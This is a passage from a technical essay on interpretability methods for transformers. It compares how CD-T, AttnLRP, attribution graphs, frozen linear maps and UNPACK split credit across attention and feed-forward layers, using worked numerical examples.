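Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by hand:

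- the IOI task, in GPT-2 small
- Greater-than, also in GPT-2 small, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- Docstring, where a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

They measured agreement with the manual circuits by ROC AUC, which is 1 if every head in the manual circuit ranks above every other head and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. CD-T averaged 0.97 and took seconds. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, often took hours and scored no higher on any task. EAP, a form of attribution patching, was about as fast as CD-T and scored slightly lower on IOI and Greater-than.

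CD-T's circuits also matched the full model's average performance with fewer heads than EAP's, though manual circuits of the same size did better than both. The underlying test measured whether a circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random ones, which is different from the abstract's phrase "80% more faithful than random circuits".

These are good results for a fast way of finding heads, but they're weak evidence for the softmax rule, because CD-T differs from ACDC and EAP in almost every respect and Hsu and colleagues didn't run CD-T with a different splitting rule. The only variation they report is replacing heads with zeros instead of averages, which made little difference on IOI and gave worse circuits on the other two tasks.

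At least two other features could explain the high scores. First, the score does not depend on sign, so the Negative Name Movers in the manual IOI circuit rank as highly as heads that help. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of CD-T's advantage to finding negative and backup heads.

The second is a correction in the appendix. Hsu and colleagues divided each score by the average for its layer, because scores from different layers had different typical sizes. If the softmax rule makes every share from a layer nine times too small, this division cancels the error. The rule can then give badly wrong shares without changing the ROC AUC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked.

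### Constant weights and the tangent rule

In the first version of *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (July 2024), Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had CD-T split only the values and multiply both parts by the actual attention weights. They acknowledged that the weights could be split too, but said that splitting only the values was easier to implement and gave reliable results. The equations above are from the third version, posted in March 2025.

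They tested that version on a BERT model that read prostate cancer pathology reports and predicted the primary Gleason score, a grade of the tumour. A circuit of 30 heads at specific positions kept 46.0% of the logit for the correct grade, compared with 41.9% for an 18-head circuit from path patching and about 1% for random circuits. These results don't show which softmax rule is better, because they also changed the model, the tasks and the score for the third version, and the CD-T and path patching circuits differ in size.

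Two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the backward method that Bach and colleagues introduced, allow a closer comparison. Ali and colleagues, who freeze the normalizer in LayerNorm, also freeze the attention weights, so credit passes only through the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this method CP-LRP and compares it with AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024 because they considered it unfaithful to ignore the attention weights.

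When AttnLRP reaches the product of weights and values, it gives half of the credit to each. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. If zᵢ is the score at position i, wᵢ its weight and R(wᵢ) the credit that the weight received, then the score gets

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · [R(wᵢ) − wᵢ · Σⱼ R(wⱼ)]

This is the tangent rule, because the bracket comes from the slope of softmax at the actual scores. AttnLRP then divides each score's credit equally between the query and the key.

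The table uses the earlier example of the head with ten positions. Source A supplies a value of 1 at the position with weight 0.9, and source B supplies that position's score of 4.39. All other values and scores are zero, so the output is 0.9. The numbers are calculated from the rules.

| Rule | A's share (value) | B's share (score) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T, with each source as β in turn | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
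| Frozen weights (CP-LRP, first version of CD-T) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Order-averaging over the whole head | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the output by 0.9. Removing B lowers it by 0.8, because the weight falls to 0.1. Freezing the weights therefore gives the correct effect for A but misses B's effect entirely. CD-T underestimates A's effect, also misses B's, and leaves most of the output unassigned because neither source produces it alone.

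AttnLRP gives both sources credit, but too little to each. Although You and colleagues describe its rules as conserving credit at each step, 0.25 of the credit disappears at the softmax in this example. The loss grows as attention becomes more concentrated. If the weight on the position is 0.99 instead of 0.9, B's share falls to 0.03, although removing B would now lower the output by 0.89. Softmax is almost flat there, so its slope does little to explain how the weight became so large.

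AttnLRP's shares also change when the same constant is added to every score, even though this doesn't affect the softmax weights. For example, adding 10 to all ten scores raises the share of the attended position's score from 0.20 to 0.65 and gives each of the other nine scores a share of −0.05. Such shifts occur in real models because a key bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query.

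### Which rule predicts the effect of removing a word

You et al. tested both methods on BERT models that classify sentences from film reviews (SST) or full reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. They masked one token at a time so that the model couldn't attend to it, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. For each text, they correlated these leave-one-out effects with each method's token scores, then averaged the correlations across texts.

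CP-LRP did much better than AttnLRP on SST (0.52 against 0.22), but the two scored about the same on IMDB (0.26 against 0.25). You et al. suggest that the gain is smaller on IMDB because longer texts contain more correlated features. Integrated gradients had correlations of about zero on both datasets.

They also ran a deletion test, which removes tokens in order of their scores, once with the highest first and once with the lowest first, and measures the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP had the larger gap on SST (0.83 against 0.79), while CP-LRP had the larger gap on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). So on SST the deletion test favors AttnLRP, while the leave-one-out correlations favor CP-LRP.

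You et al. also froze the weights in some of BERT's 12 layers and used AttnLRP in the rest. The table gives some of the resulting correlations with the leave-one-out effects.

| Layers with frozen weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

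They conclude that freezing helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this well, since freezing only the last six layers does slightly better than freezing all 12. The IMDB results fit less well, because freezing the last two layers makes the correlation worse and freezing the first nine gives the best result. But the IMDB correlations differ by at most 0.10, so I wouldn't read much into their order.

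You et al. offer two reasons why AttnLRP's softmax rule might fail. The first is that equal scores produce uniform weights that reflect no evidence about the input, and LRP then spreads credit evenly over the tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because when all the scores are equal, their shares add up to zero, so the rule loses the credit instead of spreading it. The second is that the slope at the actual scores misses the large change that follows when a token disappears. This is more plausible, and it matches what happened to B's share when the weight rose to 0.99.

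The comparison doesn't isolate the softmax rule, though, because CP-LRP also drops the equal division between weights and values. You et al. acknowledge that the gap reflects both changes. Another of their experiments suggests that the equal division does harm by itself. They built two small networks that classify handwritten digits using attention without softmax. Both compute the same function, but one multiplies the queries by the keys first, and the other multiplies the keys by the values first. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with the leave-one-out effects were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave the two networks identical scores, but these also matched the leave-one-out effects poorly, with a correlation of −0.37.

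A version of AttnLRP that divides the credit equally and then discards the attention weights' half would separate the two possible causes of AttnLRP's weaker results in BERT. If this version did as well as CP-LRP, the cause would be the softmax rule, and if it did no better than AttnLRP, the cause would be the equal division.

The SST result agrees with Yang and colleagues' test of freezing on sentiment classifiers and has the same limit. Many words that matter to such a classifier probably act like source A, since a word such as "awful" supplies content that later layers copy. An S-Inhibition head acts more like source B, so the BERT experiments don't support freezing attention in circuits that contain such heads.

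## Attribution graphs: holding attention fixed and explaining it separately

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) holds attention fixed and draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph runs from the prompt's words through small learned units to the predicted token, with a number on each connection. A follow-up from Anthropic explains the attention scores.

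### A separate model for every prompt

The units are sparse features, which are inactive on most tokens and often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as the word "digital" or names of sports. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that uses these features to imitate the feed-forward layers. Each feature takes the dot product of the residual stream at one layer with a learned encoder vector. Its activation is this dot product if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The feature then adds its activation, multiplied by learned decoder vectors, to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one.

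The imitation is far from perfect. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. With this transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers, the model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. To get closer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt:

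1. They put the transcoder's features in place of the feed-forward layers.
2. They record the attention weights and normalizers that the original model computes on the prompt, and hold them at those values.
3. At each layer and token position, they add an error term, which is the real feed-forward output minus the transcoder's imitation.

The replacement then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. This match isn't evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would make up the difference even for a useless transcoder. A more informative measure is how much of the influence on the answer starts in error terms. In the graph for one example prompt, 61% of the influence traced back to the prompt's words and the rest to error terms. In the graph for another prompt, which used scrambled spelling to request malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were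 error terms, so the graph couldn't explain why the model refused.

### Why the edges are unique

With attention weights and normalizers frozen, a feature's activation reaches a later feature's input only through additions, fixed matrices and multiplication by constants. The effect of source s on target t is therefore

edge(s → t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ adds up every route between the two through attention heads and the residual stream. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

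For example, suppose a target feature has three inputs:

- Feature S, at an earlier word, has an activation of 2. An attention head carries it to the target's position with a frozen weight of 0.9 and a frozen normalizer of 4, and the head's matrices and the target's encoder together multiply it by 2. The edge is 2 × 2 × 0.9 / 4 = 0.9.
- Feature U, at the target's own position, has an activation of 4 and a connection of −0.1. The edge is −0.4.
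- An error term contributes 0.2.

The target's input is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. If its threshold is 0.5, it activates at 0.7.

The function is linear here, so the part-alone, order-averaging, proportional and tangent rules all give the same shares, with no remainder. Yang and colleagues' theorem about linear steps also applies. *Circuit Tracing* doesn't need to split the threshold function either, because it stops assigning credit at the target's input and treats the target's activation as a new source.

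These shares are unique only once the attention weights are frozen. In the original model, a head's output is the product of an attention weight and a value, both of which depend on the input. Freezing the weight attributes the whole product to the source of the value, whereas freezing the value would attribute it to whatever produced the weight. The shares also depend on the choice of features, since a different transcoder would divide the residual stream into different parts. Ameisen and colleagues say that fixed attention patterns make attribution "a well-defined and principled operation". The linear algebra shows that the operation is well defined, but not that attention is the right thing to hold constant.

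One precedent for this approach is *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which showed that transcoders and the value side of attention form a strictly linear graph for a given input.

### Pruning needs a splitting rule

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the answer. To calculate influence, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their total. If A is the matrix of these fractions, the influence along all paths is

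B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This step is a splitting rule because it divides each feature's importance among its inputs. It uses the proportional rule with absolute values, which Bach and colleagues had considered for passing scores backward. For the target above, S gets 60%, U gets 27% and the error term gets 13%. U inhibited the target, but its influence counts the same way as support. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would give S 82%, U nothing and the error term 18%.

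Although the individual edges are unique given the freezing, the circuit that remains after pruning depends on the pruning rule. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. They typically remove nine tenths of the nodes and leave about one edge in 500.

### What the graph leaves out

Suppose a fourth feature, Q, supplied the query that made the head attend to S's word. Without Q, the head's weight would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, S's edge would be 0.1, the target's input would be −0.1, and the target would be inactive. Q's edge to the target is still zero, because the graph holds the weight at 0.9. The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the head attended to S's word.

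Ameisen and colleagues report that holding attention fixed makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model chose "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier.

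The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the model answers "B" for 1945. The graph traces the answer to features for the letter B in the list of options, but it omits the important step of how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

### Testing the graphs by perturbation

To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and measured the effects on later features and the output. In the problem 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model's answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. These results support separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but they do not support an exact account of either pathway.

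They also ran two broader tests. In the first, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on each later feature with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation averaged 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but the test didn't take signs into account, so it didn't measure whether the graphs distinguish support from opposition.

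In the second test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The errors grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalizers are responsible, because they can't rescale a perturbed stream the way the original model's normalizers would.

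Ameisen and colleagues kept attention weights fixed in both the original model and the replacement during these experiments. The tests are therefore decent evidence about the features, but they couldn't have exposed a feature like Q. They also couldn't easily show that a direct edge was wrong, because with attention fixed, a direct edge describes almost the same linear effect that the perturbation produces. The researchers acknowledge that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" and that the real test is whether effects continue through intermediate features as predicted.

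### Splitting a score into pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain where the attention scores come from. They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream at each layer as a sum of feature vectors plus a bias and an error. They then expand the score between a query position and a key position:

score = (Σᵢ qᵢ) · (Σⱼ kⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

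Here qᵢ is the query that part i of the stream produces at one position, and kⱼ is the key that part j produces at the other. If the model normalizes the stream first, the normalization is replaced with a linear version specific to the prompt.

Each term in the expanded attention score belongs to a pair, with one part from the query side and one from the key side. If the query parts are 2 and 1 and the key parts are 3 and 1, the score of 12 splits into 6, 2, 3 and 1. A rule that gives each source a single number has to allocate the cross terms among the sources, but a list of pairs can keep each term undivided. The expansion is unique once the parts are chosen, and it doesn't require holding either side fixed.

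Scores for pairs of features can also show structure that a total for each feature would hide. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that query-side "Mary" features matched key-side features for the token after "Mary". Query-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched key-side features of the same kind. Pairs that mixed the two kinds contributed little, so two independent matches drove the attention.

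For the shorter "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and reduced the aunt-or-uncle features on the key side, only in those heads' score computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This perturbation changed the attention weights, unlike those in *Circuit Tracing*, so it tested the part of the explanation that the first graphs omitted.

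They also found "correct answer" features on the key side in the multiple-choice question. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But they couldn't tell how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other words.

In the last case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, similar "banana" features feed the later features that evaluate the statement, so the sources alone don't explain the different answers. The prompts differ in which heads carry the information. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color matches, and another group when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to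 "No".

These interventions are good evidence that particular pairs affect particular answers. However, the researchers tested a handful of prompts that they chose themselves, and they did not measure how often the largest pairs predict a change in attention.

### What the pairs cost

With 100 active features at each position, one attention score expands into 10,000 feature pairs. If the final token of a 20-token prompt can attend to all 20 positions, one head has 200,000 pairs for that token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which brings the total to 28.8 million. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this "quadratic explosion". The practical response is to sort the pairs by size and read the largest.

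A pair can top the list without changing the attention weights if it adds the same large amount to every position's score. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain how positions compete for attention. A researcher has to compare the lists by hand to find out why a head didn't attend elsewhere.

It's also hard to know which head's pairs to read. A connection in the original graphs can pass through several heads in sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that no connection passes through more than one head in sequence. They can then list how much each head contributes to a connection. But the new features don't replace the feed-forward layers, so these layers are nonlinear again. Kamath and colleagues use gradients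 to assign credit through them, which brings back the tangent rule.

Other work tries to make the pairs easier to read.

- An Anthropic update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that each have their own combination of the heads' attention patterns.
- *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs into rules, where an earlier feature a and a later feature b make some output more or less likely.
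- HeadVis, a 2026 tool from the Transformer Circuits Thread, displays feature attributions for a head alongside its attention patterns on a broad range of text. This helps with a common problem, which is that a head can look quite different on one set of prompts than it does in general.

### Freezing every nonlinear step

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, goes further and freezes everything that isn't linear. Each operation in the models he studies can be written as A(x) · x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input, and he freezes A(x). For normalization and attention, Ameisen and colleagues do the same. For the activation x · σ(x), he freezes σ(x) and lets x vary, and in a gated unit, he freezes the gate and lets the content it multiplies vary.

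In code, he "detaches" the frozen quantities, which tells the software to treat them as constants when it computes slopes. The slopes then form one matrix Jᵢ for each input token, and the predicted output vector is

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. This requires linear layers without biases, which many recent open models have.

The reconstruction is accurate almost to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for models including Qwen 3 14B. The earlier version, Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. Reconstructions from the ordinary slopes, with nothing detached, were far from the output.

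In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) build the same kind of map as a four-dimensional array, with one matrix for every pair of input and output positions. They freeze attention weights and normalizers, and apply the proportional rule to each neuron, multiplying its input z by the fixed factor φ(z)/z, where φ is the activation function. For GELU, this factor is the same as in Golden's method. They collect the biases in a separate vector, so their map is exact for models with biases too. The full array would have about 9.7 billion entries for a BERT-base model and 128 tokens, so they compute only the part for one output position.

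### Exact for one input

These reconstructions are exact because of how the maps are built. If x isn't zero, we can write f(x) as [f(x)/x] · x, hold the bracketed factor fixed, and recover f(x). This works for any function, so we can use the match to check the code, but we don't learn anything about the network from it.

The map isn't unique either. In the earlier SwiGLU example, A contributed 2 to the gate's input and nothing to the content, and B contributed −1 to the gate's input and 1 to the content. Freezing the gate, as Golden does, gave B the whole output of 0.73. We could instead freeze the content and the sigmoid inside the gate, leaving the gate's input as the variable. A would then get 1.46 and B would get −0.73. Both maps are linear and reproduce the output, but B's contribution is positive in the first and negative in the second.

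An exact map can also be a poor guide to what happens when the input changes. For example, freezing two of the three factors of x³ at x = 5 gives 25x, which has the correct value at that point but a slope of 25 instead of 75.

| Map computed at x = 5 | At x = 5 (true value 125) | At x = 6 (true value 216) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen factors: 25x | 125 | 150 |
| Slope times input: 75x | 375 | 450 |
| Tangent line: 125 + 75(x − 5) | 125 | 200 |

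The frozen map is exact at 5, but when the input rises to 6, it predicts an increase of only 25, while the cube increases by 91. The slope times the input fails at 5, as the ordinary slopes failed in Golden's test, because it lacks a constant term. The tangent line has the same slope but includes that term, and it predicts the value at 6 much better than either. Even for a tiny change, the frozen map predicts only a third of the effect because its slope is wrong.

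Golden says that his matrices hold only at the input where he computed them, and that they would be "extremely different" a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate words and nobody needs to explore the space between them. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to describe one prediction, but it doesn't help with predicting the effect of changing a word, which usually moves the input much further than a small step.

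Atad and colleagues give a mathematical bound on the error after a change ε to the input X. With T for the frozen map and F for the network, it is

error ≤ ‖T‖ · ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

The first term is an upper bound on the change the map predicts, and the second is the actual change. The error can never exceed their sum, even if the predicted change is completely wrong, so the bound gives little reason to trust the map on a new input. In the cube example, the bound is 25 + 91 = 116, and the error is 66.

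Golden tested what happens when the input changes but the matrices stay fixed. He took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to the words of an unrelated prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and blended the result into the model's activations. The model then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. He sees this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. But he also found that the matrices for the final output have very few important directions. If that is also true at the intermediate layer, the matrices would map almost any words toward "Bridge", and the experiment would be weak evidence about how the model treats the new prompt.

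Atad and colleagues masked input tokens in the order their map ranked them and measured how far the final state moved. On BERT, their best version scored 0.158, while every method that combined attention matrices scored below 0.09. The advantage mostly disappeared on models that predict the next word. On Phi-1.5, for example, their best score was 0.892, but a simple average over heads and layers that included value sizes, the residual stream and normalization reached 0.934. So a map that reproduces the output exactly can still rank tokens no better than a rough approximation does.

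Their most direct test of prediction used relations such as the one between "teacher" and "school". They averaged the frozen maps from three examples of a relation in Pythia-1B, applied the average to a new subject, and checked whether it gave the same top word as the model. On most relations it did better than a method based on ordinary slopes, though both were close to chance on some. This is moderate evidence that frozen maps carry over to similar inputs, and that they can predict better than slopes when the change is large. The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to the slope method, which was designed for intermediate layers but had to start from the input embeddings. Because the test averaged maps over three examples, it also doesn't show how well the map for one prompt predicts the effect of changing that prompt.

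## Query-key scores: crediting one side or both

Suppose component 1 writes 1 to an attention head's query and 3 to its key, and component 2 writes 2 to the query and 1 to the key. The attention score is (1 + 2)(3 + 1) = 12. We could list the four products separately, one for each query-key pair, but a researcher looking for a circuit usually wants one number for each component.

Holding the query at 3 and splitting the key gives component 1 a share of 3 × 3 = 9 and component 2 a share of 3 × 1 = 3. Holding the key at 4 and splitting the query instead gives them 4 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8. The ranking reverses, although both pairs of shares add up to 12.

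Splitting the key explains why a word matched the head's existing query, while splitting the query explains where that query came from. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in GPT-2 small, reports both. It breaks down the difference between the head's scores for two names, first by what each component wrote to the query and then by what each wrote to the keys.

A researcher who wants a single number for each component can instead split the interaction terms equally between the components. The products that involve only one component are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2. The other two, 1 × 1 and 2 × 3, add up to 7, so each component gets another 3.5.

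| Rule | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query held fixed | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Key held fixed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Interaction terms halved | 6.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Part-alone, run on component 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Part-alone, run on component 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Tangent | 13 | 11 | 24 |

### Why halving equals order-averaging

The halved shares are the average of the two one-sided answers, which is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 for component 1 and (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5 for component 2. They are also the Shapley values. If component 1 comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 3, and component 2 then adds 9. If component 2 comes first, it adds 2, and component 1 then adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 6.5 and 5.5 again.

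This holds for any number of components. Let Q and K be the full query and key, and let component i contribute qᵢ and kᵢ. The average of its two one-sided shares is

½(qᵢ·K + Q·kᵢ) = qᵢ·kᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (qᵢ·kⱼ + qⱼ·kᵢ)

When components are added one at a time, component i contributes qᵢ·kᵢ plus its interaction terms with the components already present. Each other component comes before i in half of the possible orders, so averaging over orders gives the same formula. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives this formula, because the score grows with the square of the distance along the path, so its average slope is half its final slope.

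AttnLRP divides a score's credit equally between the query and the key. Passing each half to the components in proportion to what they wrote gives these shares too. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces the equal split to earlier work on LSTMs.

*RUDDER* (2018), one of those precedents, lists equal halves as an option for a product of two positive units, but favours dividing the credit in proportion to how far each unit lies above a common reference value a. With a query of 3, a key of 4 and a = 1, the distances are 2 and 3, so the query gets 4.8 and the key gets 7.2. Passing these on to the components gives 7 and 5, compared with 6.5 and 5.5 under equal halves. This rule is hard to apply to attention because queries and keys can be negative and have no natural common minimum.

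### Double counting and removal

The tangent rule adds the two one-sided shares without halving them, so its total is twice the score. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) treat this as double counting. In their example, an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make the query and by 5 to make the key, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but multiplying the slope by the input gives a predicted fall of 360. Their method, GIM, therefore divides the slopes by 2 at every product.

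The example has only one component, which supplies the whole query and key. With two components, the halved shares are a worse guide to the effect of removing one. Removing component 1 from the opening example lowers the score by 10, to 2 × 1 = 2. Its tangent share of 13 is too high by 3, and its halved share of 6.5 is too low by 3.5. Removing component 2 lowers the score by 9, compared with a tangent share of 11 and a halved share of 5.5.

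The tangent share exceeds the effect of removing a component only by the component's own term, qᵢ·kᵢ, which is tiny when the component supplies a small part of the stream. Suppose the query and key are both 10 and a component contributes 0.1 to each. Removing it lowers the score by 1.99, while its tangent share is 2 and its halved share is 1. So halving makes sense for dividing a score among all its components, or for estimating what happens when they all change together, which is what GIM is designed to do, but not for predicting the effect of removing one component. Edin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they call halving too coarse for a component that contributes more to one side than to the other.

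Halving still helped a great deal in their tests. They ran GIM with and without it on five language models and six text datasets, and measured how far the prediction fell after removing the highest-scoring words. Without halving, the fall was smaller in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-2 2B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the fall shrank from 0.59 to 0.09.

This is strong evidence for halving credit somewhere in the network, but weaker evidence for halving it at the query-key product, because GIM also halves credit at the product of weights and values and inside gated feed-forward units. Dividing every word's score by the same number wouldn't change which words rank highest, so the gain must come from halving credit more times on some routes than on others. Credit that passes through a head's values is halved once, credit that passes through its queries or keys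 is halved twice, and credit that skips the head along the residual stream isn't halved.

### Weighing queries and keys against values

A head's output also depends on its values, so a method that follows queries and keys must divide credit between them and the values. AttnLRP's repeated halving gives half to the values and a quarter each to the query and the key, before any credit is lost at the softmax. You et al. point out that the result of repeated halving depends on how the steps are grouped, as it did for x₁x₂x₃. Order-averaging over all three factors at once gives a third to each.

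If attention were a plain product of a query, a key and a value, the Shapley value would therefore give each a third of the credit. Softmax changes this split. In the earlier head with ten positions, one position has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. If either the query or the key is missing, every score is zero and each position gets a weight of 0.1. Order-averaging then gives the following fractions of the output.

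| Weight on the position | Value | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Giving the query, key and value a third of the credit each is a reasonable approximation when the head concentrates on one position. When the attention weight is only slightly above uniform, this split gives the query and key too much credit.

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) calculate the fractions separately for each head. They run all eight combinations of query, key and value, taking each from either the original prompt or an altered one. They then apply the Shapley formula to how closely the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two candidate answers. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the Name Movers' importance comes mostly from their queries, while the S-Inhibition heads' importance comes mostly from their keys.

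The result for the Name Movers agrees with the published circuit, in which the S-Inhibition heads steer those queries. The result for the S-Inhibition heads conflicts with it, because path patching showed that the Duplicate Token and Induction heads act on the S-Inhibition heads' values. One possible reason is that Saurez and colleagues score each head's direct effect on the answer, whereas the S-Inhibition heads affect the answer mostly through the Name Movers. The fractions still suggest that no fixed set of weights suits every head. Saurez and colleagues didn't run their method with fixed weights, so it's unclear how much the calculated ones improve the circuit.

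### UNPACK: every layer as a lookup

UNPACK, which Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses fixed weights of one third. It treats both attention heads and feed-forward layers as lookups, in which scores select from a list of stored vectors. In an attention head, each entry is an earlier position, the score is the query-key product, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the stored vector is the position's value. In a feed-forward layer, each entry is a neuron, the score is the neuron's input, the activation function determines how strongly the neuron is selected, and the stored vector is the neuron's row of the output matrix.

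The method starts from the answer and works backward, holding the normalizers fixed:

1. It projects every component's output at the final word onto the direction that raises the correct name's logit relative to the other name's. The result is the component's credit.
2. It divides a component's credit among its entries, according to how much each entry added to the output.
3. It divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's credit goes to whatever contributed to its input. A head's credit splits into three equal branches, for the key, the query and the value.
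4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of those components until all the credit has reached the word embeddings.

For a neuron, step 3 is the proportional rule. For an attention score, the query and key branches together split credit in the same proportions as halving. If the score from the opening example has a credit of 12, the value branch gets 4, the key branch gives the two components 3 and 1, and the query branch gives them 1.33 and 2.67. The key and query branches therefore give the components a total of 4.33 and 3.67, which is two thirds of the (6.5, 5.5) from halving. UNPACK labels each branch, so a researcher can look at the query and key sides separately.

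This treatment of softmax avoids one of AttnLRP's problems. It passes all of a position's credit to that position's score without multiplying it by a slope, so the credit doesn't vanish when the head concentrates on a single position. But a component that adds the same amount to every position's score still receives credit, even though it has no effect on the attention weights. Chen and colleagues avoid this in a separate measure of how strongly two components interact, which uses only the spread of a component's contributions across positions. *Copy Suppression* avoids it by decomposing the difference between two scores, which removes anything common to both. The recursion has no such correction, which may be one reason the earliest layer of GPT-2 small receives so much credit on every prompt.

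### Giving up exact completeness

Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. The proportional rule for GELU has the same problem. If two components contribute 10 and −9.99 to a score, they receive 1,000 and −999 times the credit being divided, and the next step back can enlarge these shares again.

UNPACK limits this by putting a floor under the denominator. Instead of dividing by the sum of the contributions, it divides by

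sign(Σ rᵢ) · max(|Σ rᵢ|, 0.8 · Σ |rᵢ|)

where rᵢ is component i's contribution. For contributions of 2 and −1, the sum is 1 and the floor is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. One unit of credit becomes 0.83 and −0.42 instead of 2 and −1. The shares now add up to 0.42, so more than half of the credit has disappeared.

The floor takes effect whenever the contributions on the weaker side make up more than a tenth of the total absolute size, which is probably common in a sum of dozens of components.

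Chen and colleagues varied the constant on 15 short passages from The Pile. They removed tokens from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and checked whether the first order lowered the probability of the model's prediction faster. It did on every passage for all constants from 0.2 to 2. With the constant at zero, which removes the floor and restores completeness, it did on only 53% of passages, about what chance would give. The sample is small, but the result shows that shares can add up exactly and still be useless for ranking tokens.

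### Six variants on one task

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues compared six variants of UNPACK on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Some variants followed only the keys, and others all three branches. For the prompt about Alice and Bob, they tested whether "Alice", the correct answer, received more credit than other words.

| Measure | Keys only | Keys, queries and values |
|---|---|---|
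| "Alice" scores above the first "Bob" | 55–78% of prompts | 99% |
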